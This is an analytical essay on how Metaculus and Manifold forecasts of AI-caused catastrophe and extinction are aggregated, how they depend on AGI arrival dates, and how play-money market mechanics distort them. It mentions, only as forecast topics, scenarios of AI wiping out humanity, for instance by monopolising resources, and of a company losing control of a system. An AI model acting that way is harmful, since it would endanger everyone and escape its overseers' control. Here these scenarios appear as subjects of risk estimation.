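The difference between the events is the largest factor. The first factor combines the effects of older forecasts, a different group of forecasters and the multiplication of many medians instead of two. It almost disappears if the calculation starts from 3.66%. The remaining factor of 2.6 is within the normal movement of the extinction question, which went from 0.3% to 0.5% in twelve days and was back at 1% by October. Some users may also enter low figures because nobody will score them after an extinction. With the October figures, the chain of conditional forecasts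 gives about 0.8% and the direct question gives 1%, which is surprisingly close for uncoordinated forecasts.

### Different people answer each question

That agreement may be partly luck, because the numbers come from very different groups of forecasters. About 1,800 people had answered the question on extinction, 413 the one on the 10% fall, 43 the one on whether a catastrophe would reach 95%, and 44 the one on whether a fall below 400 million would lead to extinction. In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one user warned that Metaculus forecasts on the same topic can be fairly inconsistent for this reason, and a commenter who worked with Metaculus also noted that each question had different predictors.

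Two Metaculus questions can have contradictory medians if different people answer them, even if each person's forecasts are consistent. Suppose a fifth of Metaculus users put extinction from AI at 30% and the rest put it at 0.5%. If all of them answer a general question on extinction, the median is 0.5%. If the worried users make up three fifths of the people who answer a question about extinction from AI, the median is 30%. Extinction from AI then appears 60 times as likely as extinction from any cause.

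Tamay thought this kind of bias was likely, because the people most concerned about global catastrophes are also more likely to forecast them and to keep their forecasts up to date. Metaculus's recency weighting makes this worse, because on a question with 44 forecasters the eight most recent forecasts carry about half the weight. This may be why the question on extinction after the population falls below 400 million showed both 22% and 29% in October 2025. Most copies from that month have 22%, but a copy of Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below...* (2021) has 29%, and both figures come from 44 forecasters. Using 29% instead of 22% raises the result of the chain of conditional forecasts from 0.8% to 1.0%. MichaelDickens also quotes a forecaster, Linch, who thought that one comment on the site had arguably changed the community's estimates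 by about 10%.

A better test would check whether each person's forecasts are consistent, using only people who answered all the questions, but the published medians don't allow this.

### Medians, means and multiplication

Even if the same people answered everything, multiplying medians could mislead. Here are three imaginary forecasters, each perfectly consistent.

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | AI's share | AI severity | Own chance of near-extinction from AI |
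|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 30% | 0.9% |
| B | 35% | 25% | 2% | 0.2% |
| C | 5% | 80% | 90% | 3.6% |
| Median | 35% | 25% | 30% | 0.9% |

The medians of the three questions match the latest Metaculus figures, and their product is 2.6%. But the median of these people's own probabilities for near-extinction from AI is 0.9%. The product is almost three times too high because A expects disasters that have little to do with AI, while C expects few disasters but thinks AI would cause most of them. Other patterns of disagreement would make the product too low. So 2.6% is not a typical forecaster's view, and it may not be any forecaster's view.

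In autumn 2024, the mean forecast was 36.1% for Metaculus's catastrophe question, 40.2% for its question on AI's share and 60.0% for AI severity. The product of these means is 8.7%, against 7.1% for the medians on the same pages. The two products are close because the forecasts on all three questions are spread over the whole scale, so a few very high ones can't pull the mean far from the median.

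The gap between median and mean is far wider on the direct questions. The question on a population below 5,000 has a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. In October 2024, will_aldred's Metaculus question had a similar gap, with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2% from 70 forecasters.

By medians, a population below 5,000 because of AI was about a seventh as likely as near-extinction from AI, as expected for a more extreme event. By means, it was more than twice as likely, and even more likely than an AI catastrophe of any size (36.1% × 40.2% ≈ 14.5%). This doesn't prove that the forecasts are incoherent, because only 44 people had answered the direct question, and the product of means can be too low if the people who give high probabilities to one step do so for all of them. But it does suggest that the good agreement between the medians is weak evidence that the whole group's beliefs are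 consistent.

The Metaculus Prediction made a similar difference in the other direction. MichaelDickens's two figures for the series, 12.16% and 3.66%, differ by a factor of 3.3, though some of this may be due to their different dates. Modest adjustments to three numbers can produce a gap of about this size when the numbers are multiplied, since lowering each by a third lowers their product by 70%.

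### What coherent forecasts must satisfy

The rule for death tolls applies whenever one event includes another, so a coherent forecaster can't give the narrower event a higher probability than the wider one. A conditional forecast must also lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how far apart two related forecasts can be. The table shows whether the community predictions, mostly from October and November 2025, meet these constraints.

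| Rule | Figures | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe is no likelier than a catastrophe from any cause | 9.5% and 35% | Yes, automatically |
| AI's share times AI severity is no higher than the severity of catastrophes in general | 8.1% and 10% | Yes, narrowly |
| Extinction is no likelier than near-extinction | 1% and 3.5% | Yes |
| AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people is no likelier than near-extinction from AI | 2% and 2.8% | Yes, narrowly |
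| Extinction from any cause is at least as likely as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people who then die out by 2100 | 1% and up to 2% | Only if they die out no more than half the time |

The series always satisfies the rule about AI catastrophes, because multiplying by a probability can't produce a larger number. This is an advantage of asking conditional questions, but it doesn't help with questions outside the series, such as the one on a population below 5,000.

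The rule on general severity holds only if AI is considered alone. All causes together should account for the 10%. AI contributes 27% × 30% = 8.1 percentage points, which leaves about two points for all other causes. On Metaculus, 30 forecasters put the share of "other risks" at 20.6%, and the severity forecast for those risks was 23.9%. Those risks would add 4.9 points, bringing the total to 13% before nuclear war and biotechnology are counted. The forecasts are therefore inconsistent unless AI and the "other risks" overlap considerably. The inconsistency is fairly small, and it depends on two of the least popular questions in the comparison.

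Any fall to fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 would be fast enough to count as a catastrophe. To get there from 8.2 billion people, the population would have to shrink by an average of about 18% a year, so it would lose far more than 10% in some five-year period and more than 95% in some 25-year period. However, the wordings on causes differ, so an engineered pandemic could count for the question on 5,000 survivors but not for the series.

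The forecasts most likely to contradict each other are still the 2% for AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people and the 1% for extinction from any cause. Both can be right only if the survivors die out in at most half of cases. An AI that had killed all but one in a million people would probably kill the rest more often than that, unless it was keeping them alive on purpose. But a small change would remove the conflict. If the true medians were 1.5% and 1.3%, the forecasts would be consistent even if the survivors died out in more than 80% of cases, and a handful of new forecasts on the question with fewer forecasters could move its median that far.

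## Forecasts of catastrophe that depend on when AGI arrives

Some forecasters think AGI will be more dangerous if it arrives soon, because researchers will have had less time to learn how to control it. Anyone who believes this needs a separate chance of catastrophe for each possible arrival date. To get one overall figure, they can split the future into periods, multiply the chance that AGI arrives in each period by the chance of catastrophe if it does, and add up the results:

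Total risk = Σ P(AGI arrives in period i) × P(catastrophe, given arrival in period i)

The Ragnarök series multiplies the probabilities of the steps along one path to disaster, while this formula adds the probabilities of mutually exclusive paths. The last period has to include the possibility that AGI never arrives, so that the probabilities of the periods add up to 100%. The total is a weighted average of the conditional risks, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them.

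### Lifland's example

In *Forecasting thread*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (posting as elifland, 2022) asked readers of two online forums how likely existential catastrophe is, depending on when AGI arrives, and gave his own forecasts. Existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
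| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

Lifland thought AGI would be most dangerous if it arrived before 2030, but he considered that unlikely, so this scenario adds only about 5 points to the total. The period he considered least dangerous adds the most, because he thought AGI was most likely to arrive then.

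Lifland explained why the risk falls by only 20 points from the first period to the last. He split his 50% chance of a good outcome into three cases. In the first (10%), aligning AI with human intentions is fairly easy, so the date hardly matters. In the second (20%), researchers solve the problem mainly through hard technical work, and extra years help more than in the other two cases. In the third (20%), they also need governments and companies to slow down. Lifland was unsure whether a later date would help with that, because the developers leading the race by then might not care about safety at all.

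### The Metaculus version

A commenter on Lifland's thread reported in October 2022 that the exercise had become a Metaculus question. In October 2025, the forecasts on Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022) were 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. They start close to Lifland's figures but fall much faster for later arrival dates.

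Metaculus does not combine these into a total, which would also require a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It has two long-running questions on that timing. The user Anthony (2020) opened the one on "weakly general" AI in January 2020, and the one on "general" AI followed in August.

The weaker version requires a single system that can do several things an educated person can do. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, these include solving the maths section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) from images and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The system must also pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell an AI from a person in conversation.

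The stronger version requires a system to pass a harder Turing test and to have enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly...*, which copies the criteria, describes a two-hour test in which participants can send text, images and audio.

The next table shows how the median dates have moved. The early figures come from The Decoder, the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022). The rest come from the Metaculus pages.

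| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | About 2070 | The Decoder; Sarma and colleagues |
| 2022 | October 2042 | 2041 | The Decoder; McAleese |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July and August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus; Metaculus |
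| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Late July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The 2022 figures come from different months, which is probably why the weaker system appears to arrive later than the stronger one. Nearly all of the movement towards earlier dates happened before 2024. Between December 2024 and June 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved 18 months later, so it stayed about two years away. Then, within weeks, the median moved about ten months earlier for the weaker system and more than two years earlier for the stronger one. About 1,800 and 1,900 people had forecast on the two questions by then, but Metaculus's weighting means that a few dozen active forecasters could account for much of the change.

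Either date may be a poor match for the arrival of a dangerous AI. Sarma and colleagues note that the criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI, which probably makes the dates too early for anyone using a broader definition. In January 2026, the user fergusq went further in a comment on *AI risk timelines*, arguing that meeting the weak criteria does not imply that a system is dangerous.

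The criteria could also make the dates too late. A chatbot might fail a Turing test because it refuses requests that a person would answer. The weak question also limits how many SAT exams the system may have seen in training, and few developers could show that they stayed within the limit. A company could therefore build an AI that could do most office work, or cause a catastrophe, before either question resolved.

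### Combining the two forecasts

In late July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028, 50% by November 2030 and 75% by October 2036. If the probability is spread evenly between the first two dates, the chance of arrival before 2030 is about 42%. The split of the probability after 2036 is a guess, but it matters less because the later risks are similar.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival, July 2026 | Existential risk, October 2025 | Contribution to total |
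|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 42% | 50% | 21.0% |
| 2030–2039 | 40% | 28% | 11.2% |
| 2040–2059 | 12% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 2060 or later, or never | 6% | 15% | 0.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 35.0% |

The total stays between about 30% and 39% however the probability is spread between and beyond the three dates. It is about 30% with the AGI arrival dates forecast in October 2025, the same month as the risk forecasts. That is about three times the 9.5% implied by the Ragnarök series that month, though the two figures cover different events.

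The total is more sensitive to what people mean by AGI. A commenter asked Lifland which definition he was using, and the same question applies to the Metaculus version. If forecasters were thinking of a more powerful system that would arrive five years after Metaculus's "general AI", every date in the table should be five years later, and the total would drop to about 24%.

### Five years after AGI

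A total of 30% is hard to reconcile with the 2% forecast in the same month on will_aldred's question about extinction five years after AGI. According to Metaculus, that forecast had fallen to 1% by late July 2026, with 168 forecasters.

The gap is even wider when the comparison is limited to early AGI arrival, which is the fairest comparison. The question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036, so unless staff extend it, its five-year window can end by then only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. For AGI in 2025–2029, forecasters on the other question put the existential risk at 50%, or 25 times as high. The calculations below start from the 30% total because the rest of the evidence also covers later arrival dates.

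#### Extinction and other existential catastrophes

Part of the gap must come from existential catastrophes that leave survivors. The best available figure for how much comes from a question based on Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, an essay by two computer scientists. They describe five futures:

- AI-Fizzle, in which AI soon runs out of steam;
- Futurama, in which it brings great advances and civilisation continues in a recognisable form;
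- AI-Dystopia, in which civilisation also continues but AI does great harm;
- Singularia, in which AIs act as benevolent gods;
- Paperclipalypse, in which AI causes human extinction or something similar.

The essay gives no probabilities. In July 2025, 230 forecasters on Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) put Paperclipalypse at 16.5%. The question resolves in 2050. If the same people had made all these forecasts, extinction "or similar" would make up a bit more than half of the 30% for existential catastrophe.

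The 16.5% may be too high, though. People with little evidence tend to spread their probability over the options listed, and an even split over five options gives each one 20%. On Manifold, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* had Paperclipalypse at only 7% in December 2025, with 77 traders. That market runs to 2150, a hundred years longer than the Metaculus question, which should make extinction more likely. However, traders who bet on Paperclipalypse can't collect if they are right. The market also had Singularia at 38%, nearly twice the Metaculus figure, so its traders may have been more optimistic about AI.

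#### The five-year window

An AI that causes human extinction might take more than five years to do so. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300, when...* (2022) concerns the date of the last human's death. It assumes that AI causes extinction, so the forecast doesn't measure how likely that is. The median forecast was March 2046 in early 2025, with 66 forecasters, and February 2046 that October, with 71. The middle half of the October forecast ran from May 2033 to 2086.

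In the same month, the median date for general AI was June 2033, nearly 13 years before the median date of the last death. If AGI arrived then, the five-year window would end in June 2038. Roughly a third of the probability for the last death falls before that date, so the window alone could cut a forecast of extinction to a third. The window makes less difference to the Paperclipalypse figure, which already excludes anything after 2050. About two thirds of the AI extinctions before 2050 would fall within the window, which would lower the figure from 16.5% to about 11%.

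The calculation is crude because it uses a single date for AGI. If AI kills everyone, AGI probably arrives before the median date, and a quarter of the probability for the date of the last death falls before June 2033.

#### A low bar for AGI

If the five years begin when a fairly weak system passes a set of tests, much of that time could pass before any AI is able to kill everyone. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months, with an upper quartile of 117 months. Those figures put the chance of a gap longer than five years at somewhat over a third.

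If only a superintelligent AI could cause extinction, the low bar for AGI would reduce the forecast by about a third, from 11% to 7%. This probably overstates the effect, since the dates for the last human's death already allow for some delay. The definition of AGI therefore can't explain most of the gap between 30% and 2%.

#### Who answers the question

After these adjustments, the forecast is still several times higher than 2%. Differences in who answered could easily account for the remaining gap. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that when two groups with opposing views considered the same question on AI existential catastrophe, the median pair's forecasts differed by 22.7 percentage points.

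Lifland's original thread appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where many readers already worried about AI. If similar people answered the Metaculus version, its median would be high. But the other question also has a worried minority, including will_aldred, who wrote it and put the chance of doom at around 60% in the announcement, *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*.

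Such a minority barely affects the median but raises the mean, which was 13.2% in October 2024. That is slightly above the 11% that remains after allowing for extinction and the five-year window, so using the mean would leave no gap. The most likely explanation is that the difference in events accounts for a factor of about three, and that the rest mostly depends on which side of a divided crowd the median falls on.

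Other questions in the same series shouldn't be used to settle the matter. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) states that they assume AGI has not caused extinction unless otherwise indicated. In July 2025, 38 forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024) had a median of 8.85 billion people and gave a 1% chance of fewer than 5 billion, down from 3% among 28 forecasters in October 2024. That 1% covers only worlds in which humanity survives. Adding the October 2025 figure for extinction brings the total risk of mass death to about 3%.

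### Why earlier dates need not raise the risk

When the median date for AGI moves closer, forecasts of catastrophe should rise by an amount that depends on how much the risks for early and late arrival differ. The table applies both sets of risks to two sets of dates. The median date is about 2050 in Lifland's 2022 forecast and November 2030 in the Metaculus forecast.

| | Lifland's dates, 2022 | Metaculus dates, July 2026 |
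|---|---|---|
| Lifland's risks | 50% | 56% |
| Metaculus risks, October 2025 | 22% | 35% |

Using Lifland's risk estimates, moving AGI's arrival 20 years earlier raises the total risk by less than 6 percentage points. Even if AGI were certain to arrive between 2025 and 2030, the total would rise only to 60%. The Metaculus estimates fall faster the later AGI arrives, so the same 20-year shift adds 13 points.

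Both rows keep the risk for each period fixed. But news that makes people expect AGI sooner can also change how dangerous they expect it to be. For example, they might learn that current methods are enough to build AGI and that the resulting systems are easier to control than they feared. The change in Metaculus dates between October 2025 and July 2026 raises the total from 30% to 35%. If the risk if AGI arrives before 2030 had fallen from 50% to 38% over the same months, the total would have stayed at 30%.

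The forecast on the extinction question fell from 2% to 1% even as the median date for general AI moved two and a half years earlier. This is weak evidence, because Metaculus rounds the figures it displays and a change from 1.5% to 1.4% would look the same.

A distant deadline is another reason a forecast might change little when AGI is expected sooner. On a question about catastrophe before 2100, moving the expected arrival of AGI from 2033 to 2030 adds only three years of risk to nearly seventy, whereas moving it from 2110 to 2090 brings a new danger inside the deadline.

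### Why the forecasts don't show that timing causes risk

A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if AGI arrives in the late 2020s and 28% if it arrives in the 2030s is not necessarily claiming that delaying AGI would reduce the risk, because the two scenarios may differ in more than the date.

Suppose there is an even chance that the United States and China are in an all-out race to build AGI. If they are, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2030, and the risk of catastrophe is 50% whenever it arrives. If they are not, those figures are 20% and 10%. A forecaster who knows all this should give a 42% risk if AGI arrives before 2030 and 18% if it arrives later, even though the date itself has no effect on the risk. A government that delayed AGI by five years without ending the race would leave the risk at 50%.

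There are also good reasons to think timing matters. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point. The yearly risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers is only about 0.003%, so on these numbers a delay is worthwhile.

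Other new technologies weaken the case for delay. McAleese distinguishes "state risks", which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from "step risks", which come with a single event such as the creation of superintelligence. Engineered pandemics and other step risks add up to about 8% this century, and a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent them. Waiting could also make AI more dangerous. As computer chips get cheaper, more groups can afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. A war before then could also make cooperation between countries much harder.

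The Metaculus forecasts are 22 points lower for AGI in the 2030s than for AGI in the late 2020s. Between the midpoints of those periods, the drop is about three points a year, or three times McAleese's rate. The forecasters may think safety research will go faster. They may also associate early AGI with a reckless race, as in the example, and the published figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. Lifland's reasoning also combines them. He expected later dates to give researchers more time, which is a causal claim, but he also thought later dates were "probably associated with more warning shots", which need not be a causal link.

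The same caution applies to expert forecasts made separately for slow and rapid AI progress. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials make little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a probability alone whether a given action would change it. They recommend questions conditional on policies and investments. Those would be more useful, but a difference between the conditional forecasts still wouldn't show a policy's effect. Governments are more likely to sign a treaty to slow AI down after a frightening accident, so the forecast risk could be higher with a treaty than without one, even if the treaty reduced the risk.

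## Play-money markets on AI extinction at Manifold

Manifold traders give AI a much higher chance of wiping out humanity this century than Metaculus forecasters do. James Dillard's market *Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100* stood at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders, according to the listing *Markets by James Dillard*. The nearest Metaculus question, on whether AI will reduce the human population to fewer than 5,000 by 2100, stood at 2% in October 2025.

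Some of the difference probably comes from how the two sites combine opinions. The Metaculus figure is a median, and the mean on that question was far higher. A market price is closer to a mean, weighted by how much each person stakes. Suppose traders holding 80% of the mana put the risk at 1%, and traders holding the other 20% put it at 66%. If they all bet to maximize the long-run growth of their mana, the price would be 14%.

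Manifold's prices are also inconsistent with each other. In December 2025, its market on Aaronson and Barak's five AI worlds had extinction "or similar" at 7%, half of Dillard's figure, even though the five-worlds market runs 50 years longer.

### The 2030 markets

Martin Randall created the counterpart with an earlier deadline, *Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2030*. Another market covers extinction from any cause by the same date and resolves to NO if any human is alive on 1 January 2030. In the comments, a trader called jack noted that the any-cause market had the lower probability, even though it is broader. The trader attributed this to poor incentives on extinction questions and to the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it.

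In an ordinary market, traders would profit from the contradiction until it disappeared. If the AI market is at 8% and the any-cause market is at 5%, a trader can buy NO in the first for M0.92 and YES in the second for M0.05. If anyone is alive in 2030, the pair pays M1, a profit of M0.03 on M0.97. But the total return is only 3%, and the trader may have to wait years for it.

jack also defended a 14% forecast as higher than most but not absurd, using a chain of Metaculus forecasts from the time:

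- a 50% chance of weakly general AI by the start of 2027;
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that;
- a 50% chance that the transition goes badly;
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people;
- a 40% chance that humanity then dies out.

The product is 3.6%, but jack thought the true figure was much higher because the steps are correlated. Metaculus forecasters have since become more optimistic about the last two steps. With the late 2025 figures of 30% and 22%, the product falls to 0.8%.

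### How a trade moves the price

Most trades on Manifold are with an automated market maker, software that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and adjusts the price after each trade. In the simplest design, a constant-product pool, the number of YES shares multiplied by the number of NO shares stays the same. The price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool.

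Suppose a pool has 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares, so the price is 50%, and someone spends M100 on YES. The software creates 100 shares of each kind, since a pair is worth M1, and adds them to the pool. It then gives the buyer YES shares until the number of YES shares times the number of NO shares is back to 1,000 × 1,000. The pool now has 1,100 NO shares, so it must keep 909 YES shares, and the buyer gets the other 191. The new price is 1,100 ÷ 2,009, or about 54.8%. In a pool that starts with 100 of each, the same bet leaves 200 NO and 50 YES shares and raises the price to 80%.

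Manifold's actual formula is more general. According to its 2022 documentation page, *Guide to Market Types*, the site holds constant a weighted geometric mean of the numbers of YES shares (Y) and NO shares (N) in the pool. The weights depend on the starting probability (p), which the market's creator chooses. The constant is Y^p × N^(1−p), and the price of YES is pN ÷ (pN + (1 − p)Y). At p = 50%, this works like the constant-product pool. Other values let the creator open a market at, say, 5% with equal numbers of YES and NO shares.

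The table shows the effect of a M100 bet in each case, ignoring fees.

| Opening price | Shares of each kind in the pool | M100 bet on | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | YES | 54.8% |
| 50% | 100 | YES | 80% |
| 5% | 1,000 | YES | 26% |
| 5% | 1,000 | NO | 4.5% |

Raising the price of an unlikely event costs much less than lowering it. After the M100 bet that takes the price from 5% to 26%, a trader would have to spend about M837 on NO to bring it back to 5%, and could win only M100. A market that opened at 50% and later fell to 5% is harder to move. The same M100 on YES would take it to about 10%, and reversing that bet would cost about M1,320, again to win M100.

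### Markets with only a few traders

Manifold adds shares to the pool as more people trade, so prices in popular markets are harder to move. Dillard's market had a volume of M4.2 million. Most of the site's other markets on AI catastrophe are far smaller.

| Market | Traders | Volume | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | 814 | M4.2 million | 14% | June 2026 |
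| Reason for survival to 2035 | 28 | M2,716 | 33% for "AI winter" | September 2025 |
| Organisation responsible for extinction | 9 | M496 | 55% for Anthropic | May 2026 |
| Rogue AI kills 1 million people before 2100 | 8 | M338 | 78%, adding up all the dates | February 2026 |
| AI kills over 5% of humans before 2030 | 7 | M605 | 5% | March 2025 |

Very little money can change the prices in Manifold's market on which organisation would be responsible for human extinction. In April 2026, OpenAI's price was 24%, with eight traders and a volume of M446. By May, it was 48%, with one more trader and M50 more in volume, and four other answers had fallen. Manifold has sold mana at M100 to the dollar, so about 50 cents' worth of trading doubled OpenAI's price.

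Prices in small markets can also be out of date. The rogue-AI market had the same prices and volume in June 2025 and February 2026, so apparently nobody traded in it during those eight months.

The smallest example, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human...*, has two traders and a volume of M230. Its probability that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people is 66% if there is an AI catastrophe before 2050 and the response is insufficient, and 4% if the response is adequate. It is sensible that the risk is higher when the response is insufficient, but the numbers reflect the opinions of at most two people.

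Ihor Kendiukhov created the market on the responsible organisation and several others like it. He writes in *AI Doom Markets* that the most active was "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" Its leading answer was AI gradually monopolising resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. Jonathan Ray, another user, created a market on whether an AI that wipes out humanity will resolve the relevant markets correctly.

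Manifold's market *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* refunds everyone if humanity dies out, so traders can collect on any of its answers. In July 2025, traders put "AI winter" at 42%, benign superintelligence at 30%, an effective international moratorium at 15% and other reasons at 13%. By September, one more trader and M121 more in volume had lowered "AI winter" to 33%.

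The answers' names are misleading, though. The creator later said the market will resolve to "AI winter" if people are alive and politicians have not significantly restrained AI, even if superintelligence is still a realistic possibility. It will resolve to "benign superintelligence" if a superintelligence exists and humanity survives, even if the AI is malign and has killed many people. A trader who expects AI to keep improving quickly without reaching superintelligence by 2035 would therefore buy "AI winter".

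### Why people trade for mana

Manifold says its traders compete for social prestige and a sense of progression. Users could once turn any mana they earned into charitable donations, at $1 for every M100, but by 2024 Manifold had restricted this to a few prize questions. In the discussion under Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one trader described mana as a record of how well they predict, and said it mattered little whether they had M100,000 or M1 million. Another said they came to the site to have fun and de-stress.

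These motives can produce careful forecasts, since people will work hard for a good record. But traders may also spend mana to make a point. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critique by a regular user, reports that in a handful of long-term markets, often about AI extinction, a few very rich traders have held the price where they want it, even though this is almost certain to lose them mana. Traders would be less inclined to do this with real money, because they have other uses for it.

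A market with many traders can still be pegged, because wealth on Manifold is very unequal. Manifold has offered new users M1,000, while one trader in a January 2026 discussion mentioned a balance of M2 million, nearly half the total volume of Dillard's market.

In theory, rich traders should have more influence because they got rich by predicting well. The critique lists several other ways to get mana:

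- buying it;
- creating popular questions;
- betting on personal markets about tasks that traders set themselves;
- trading in "whalebait" markets, where the outcome depends on what the richest users spend;
- gambling with an account and abandoning it if the bets go badly.

### Loans, interest and distant closing dates

Traders pay for shares upfront but collect only when the market resolves. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that this delay pushes prices toward 50%. Suppose everyone in a market thinks extinction has a 1% chance and considers M1 at the closing date to be worth M0.90 today. A NO share is then worth about M0.89 to them, so they buy NO only when the price of YES is above about 11%. They don't buy YES above 0.9% either, so any price between 0.9% and 11% can persist.

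The effect is extreme in a market that runs to 2100. At a price of 14%, a NO share costs M0.86 and pays M1 if humanity survives, a return of 16% over more than 73 years, or about 0.2% a year. Anyone who can earn more in other markets has no reason to hold NO until 2100, even if they are certain of winning. Selling earlier would make a profit only if the price fell first. A price of 14% could therefore persist even if every trader thought the risk was 1%.

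Manifold's loans reduce this problem by returning part of a trader's stake early. The site used to lend back 2% of the outstanding stake each day, and later 1%. At 1%, a trader gets back 63% of the stake within 100 days and 97% within a year. The trader repays the loan when the market resolves.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that loans help only a little. In its example, a trader bets M100 on a fair coin flip a week away and discounts the future by 1% a day. The bet has an expected loss of M6.8 without loans and M6.6 with them. Loans help far more over a long period. For a trader who is certain of NO in Dillard's market and discounts the future by 5% a year, holding a NO share until 2100 costs the equivalent of M0.83 today without loans, and less than M0.01 with unlimited 1% loans for the whole period. As the article says, loans still can't make the bet profitable, because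 the trader pays the full stake before getting any of it back.

In January 2026, Manifold capped a user's total loans at 100% of net worth and loans on any one market at 5%. A trader near the total cap who puts mana into a 2100 market has less room to borrow for other bets. One trader commented that the total cap pushes people towards short-term markets. Another, who had reached the cap, raised the minimum edge they would bet on from 1.8% to 4% after free daily loans became unavailable for a time. Manifold also introduced loans that charge 0.03% interest a day, about 11.6% a year, so using one to fund a bet that returns 0.2% a year would lose mana.

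Paying interest on traders' positions would make long-term bets more attractive. Manifold briefly offered 5% a year in January 2026. On a NO position worth M86 in Dillard's market, that is M4.30 a year, so four years of interest would exceed the M14 the trader could win from the bet itself. Manifold withdrew the interest partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it.

Interest might not have brought in many traders anyway. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) argues that good traders would still prefer short-term markets, where they can use their skill more often. One trader replied that most people don't notice small differences in expected profit, but are discouraged by the lack of feedback and can't be sure that Manifold will still exist in 2029. This problem is worst in extinction markets that run to 2100, since few of today's traders will live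 to see the result.

### Opinion poll or forecast?

A commenter on *AI Doom Markets* called such markets "mana-weighted polls", because traders can't benefit if their YES shares win. Traders who think the price is too high also have little reason to bet against it, since they would earn only 0.2% a year. So many people probably trade to register an opinion.

Manifold's general record gives only limited support for reading the 14% as a forecast. Manifold says its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. An error of that size would matter little at 50% but would make a 5% price for mass death from AI nearly meaningless. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* finds a systematic bias towards YES, and reports that in one forecasting contest Manifold did worse than a simple average of the same number of people's predictions. It also gives Manifold a worse Brier score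 than Metaculus (0.168 against 0.111), though the two sites' questions differ. It says loans plausibly keep Manifold's long-term markets accurate, but that nobody has demonstrated this.

Play-money prices can reveal private information. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* recounts how insiders' trades on Manifold in 2023 gave away a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI before its release. Those traders had private knowledge of something that everyone would soon be able to check. Nobody has comparable knowledge about the year 2100, but an employee who learned that an AI company had lost control of a system could buy YES in Dillard's market and sell at a profit once the news spread. A sudden rise in the price would therefore deserve more attention than the 14% itself.

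## Why a bet on human extinction cannot pay the winner, and what that does to prices

A trader who correctly bets on human extinction will not be alive to collect, a problem the economist Robin Hanson raised in *Refuge Markets*. Many people conclude that market prices for extinction must therefore be too low. That conclusion depends on several premises, which are more plausible for a market that ends in 2030 than for one that ends in 2100.

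### The argument

1. A YES share pays only if everyone is dead.
2. Dead people have no use for a payment.
3. A YES share is therefore worth only what another trader will pay for it before the end.
4. A NO share pays whenever its holder is alive to collect, so it looks safe to anyone who counts only the futures they survive.
5. Traders therefore buy too little YES and too much NO, and the price understates the risk.

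Some algebra shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a trader believes the event has probability q, and a YES share costs c and pays $1. Let w be the value to the trader of a dollar if the event happens, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. Buying YES gains 1 − c in the first case and loses c in the second, so it is worthwhile only if q·w·(1 − c) is greater than (1 − q)·c. This means that the price has to be below

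wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q)

For an ordinary event, w is 1 and the limit is q. For extinction, w is 0, so the limit is 0 whatever the trader believes. Buying NO is worthwhile whenever YES costs more than the limit, so even someone who is 90% sure of extinction should buy NO when YES costs one cent.

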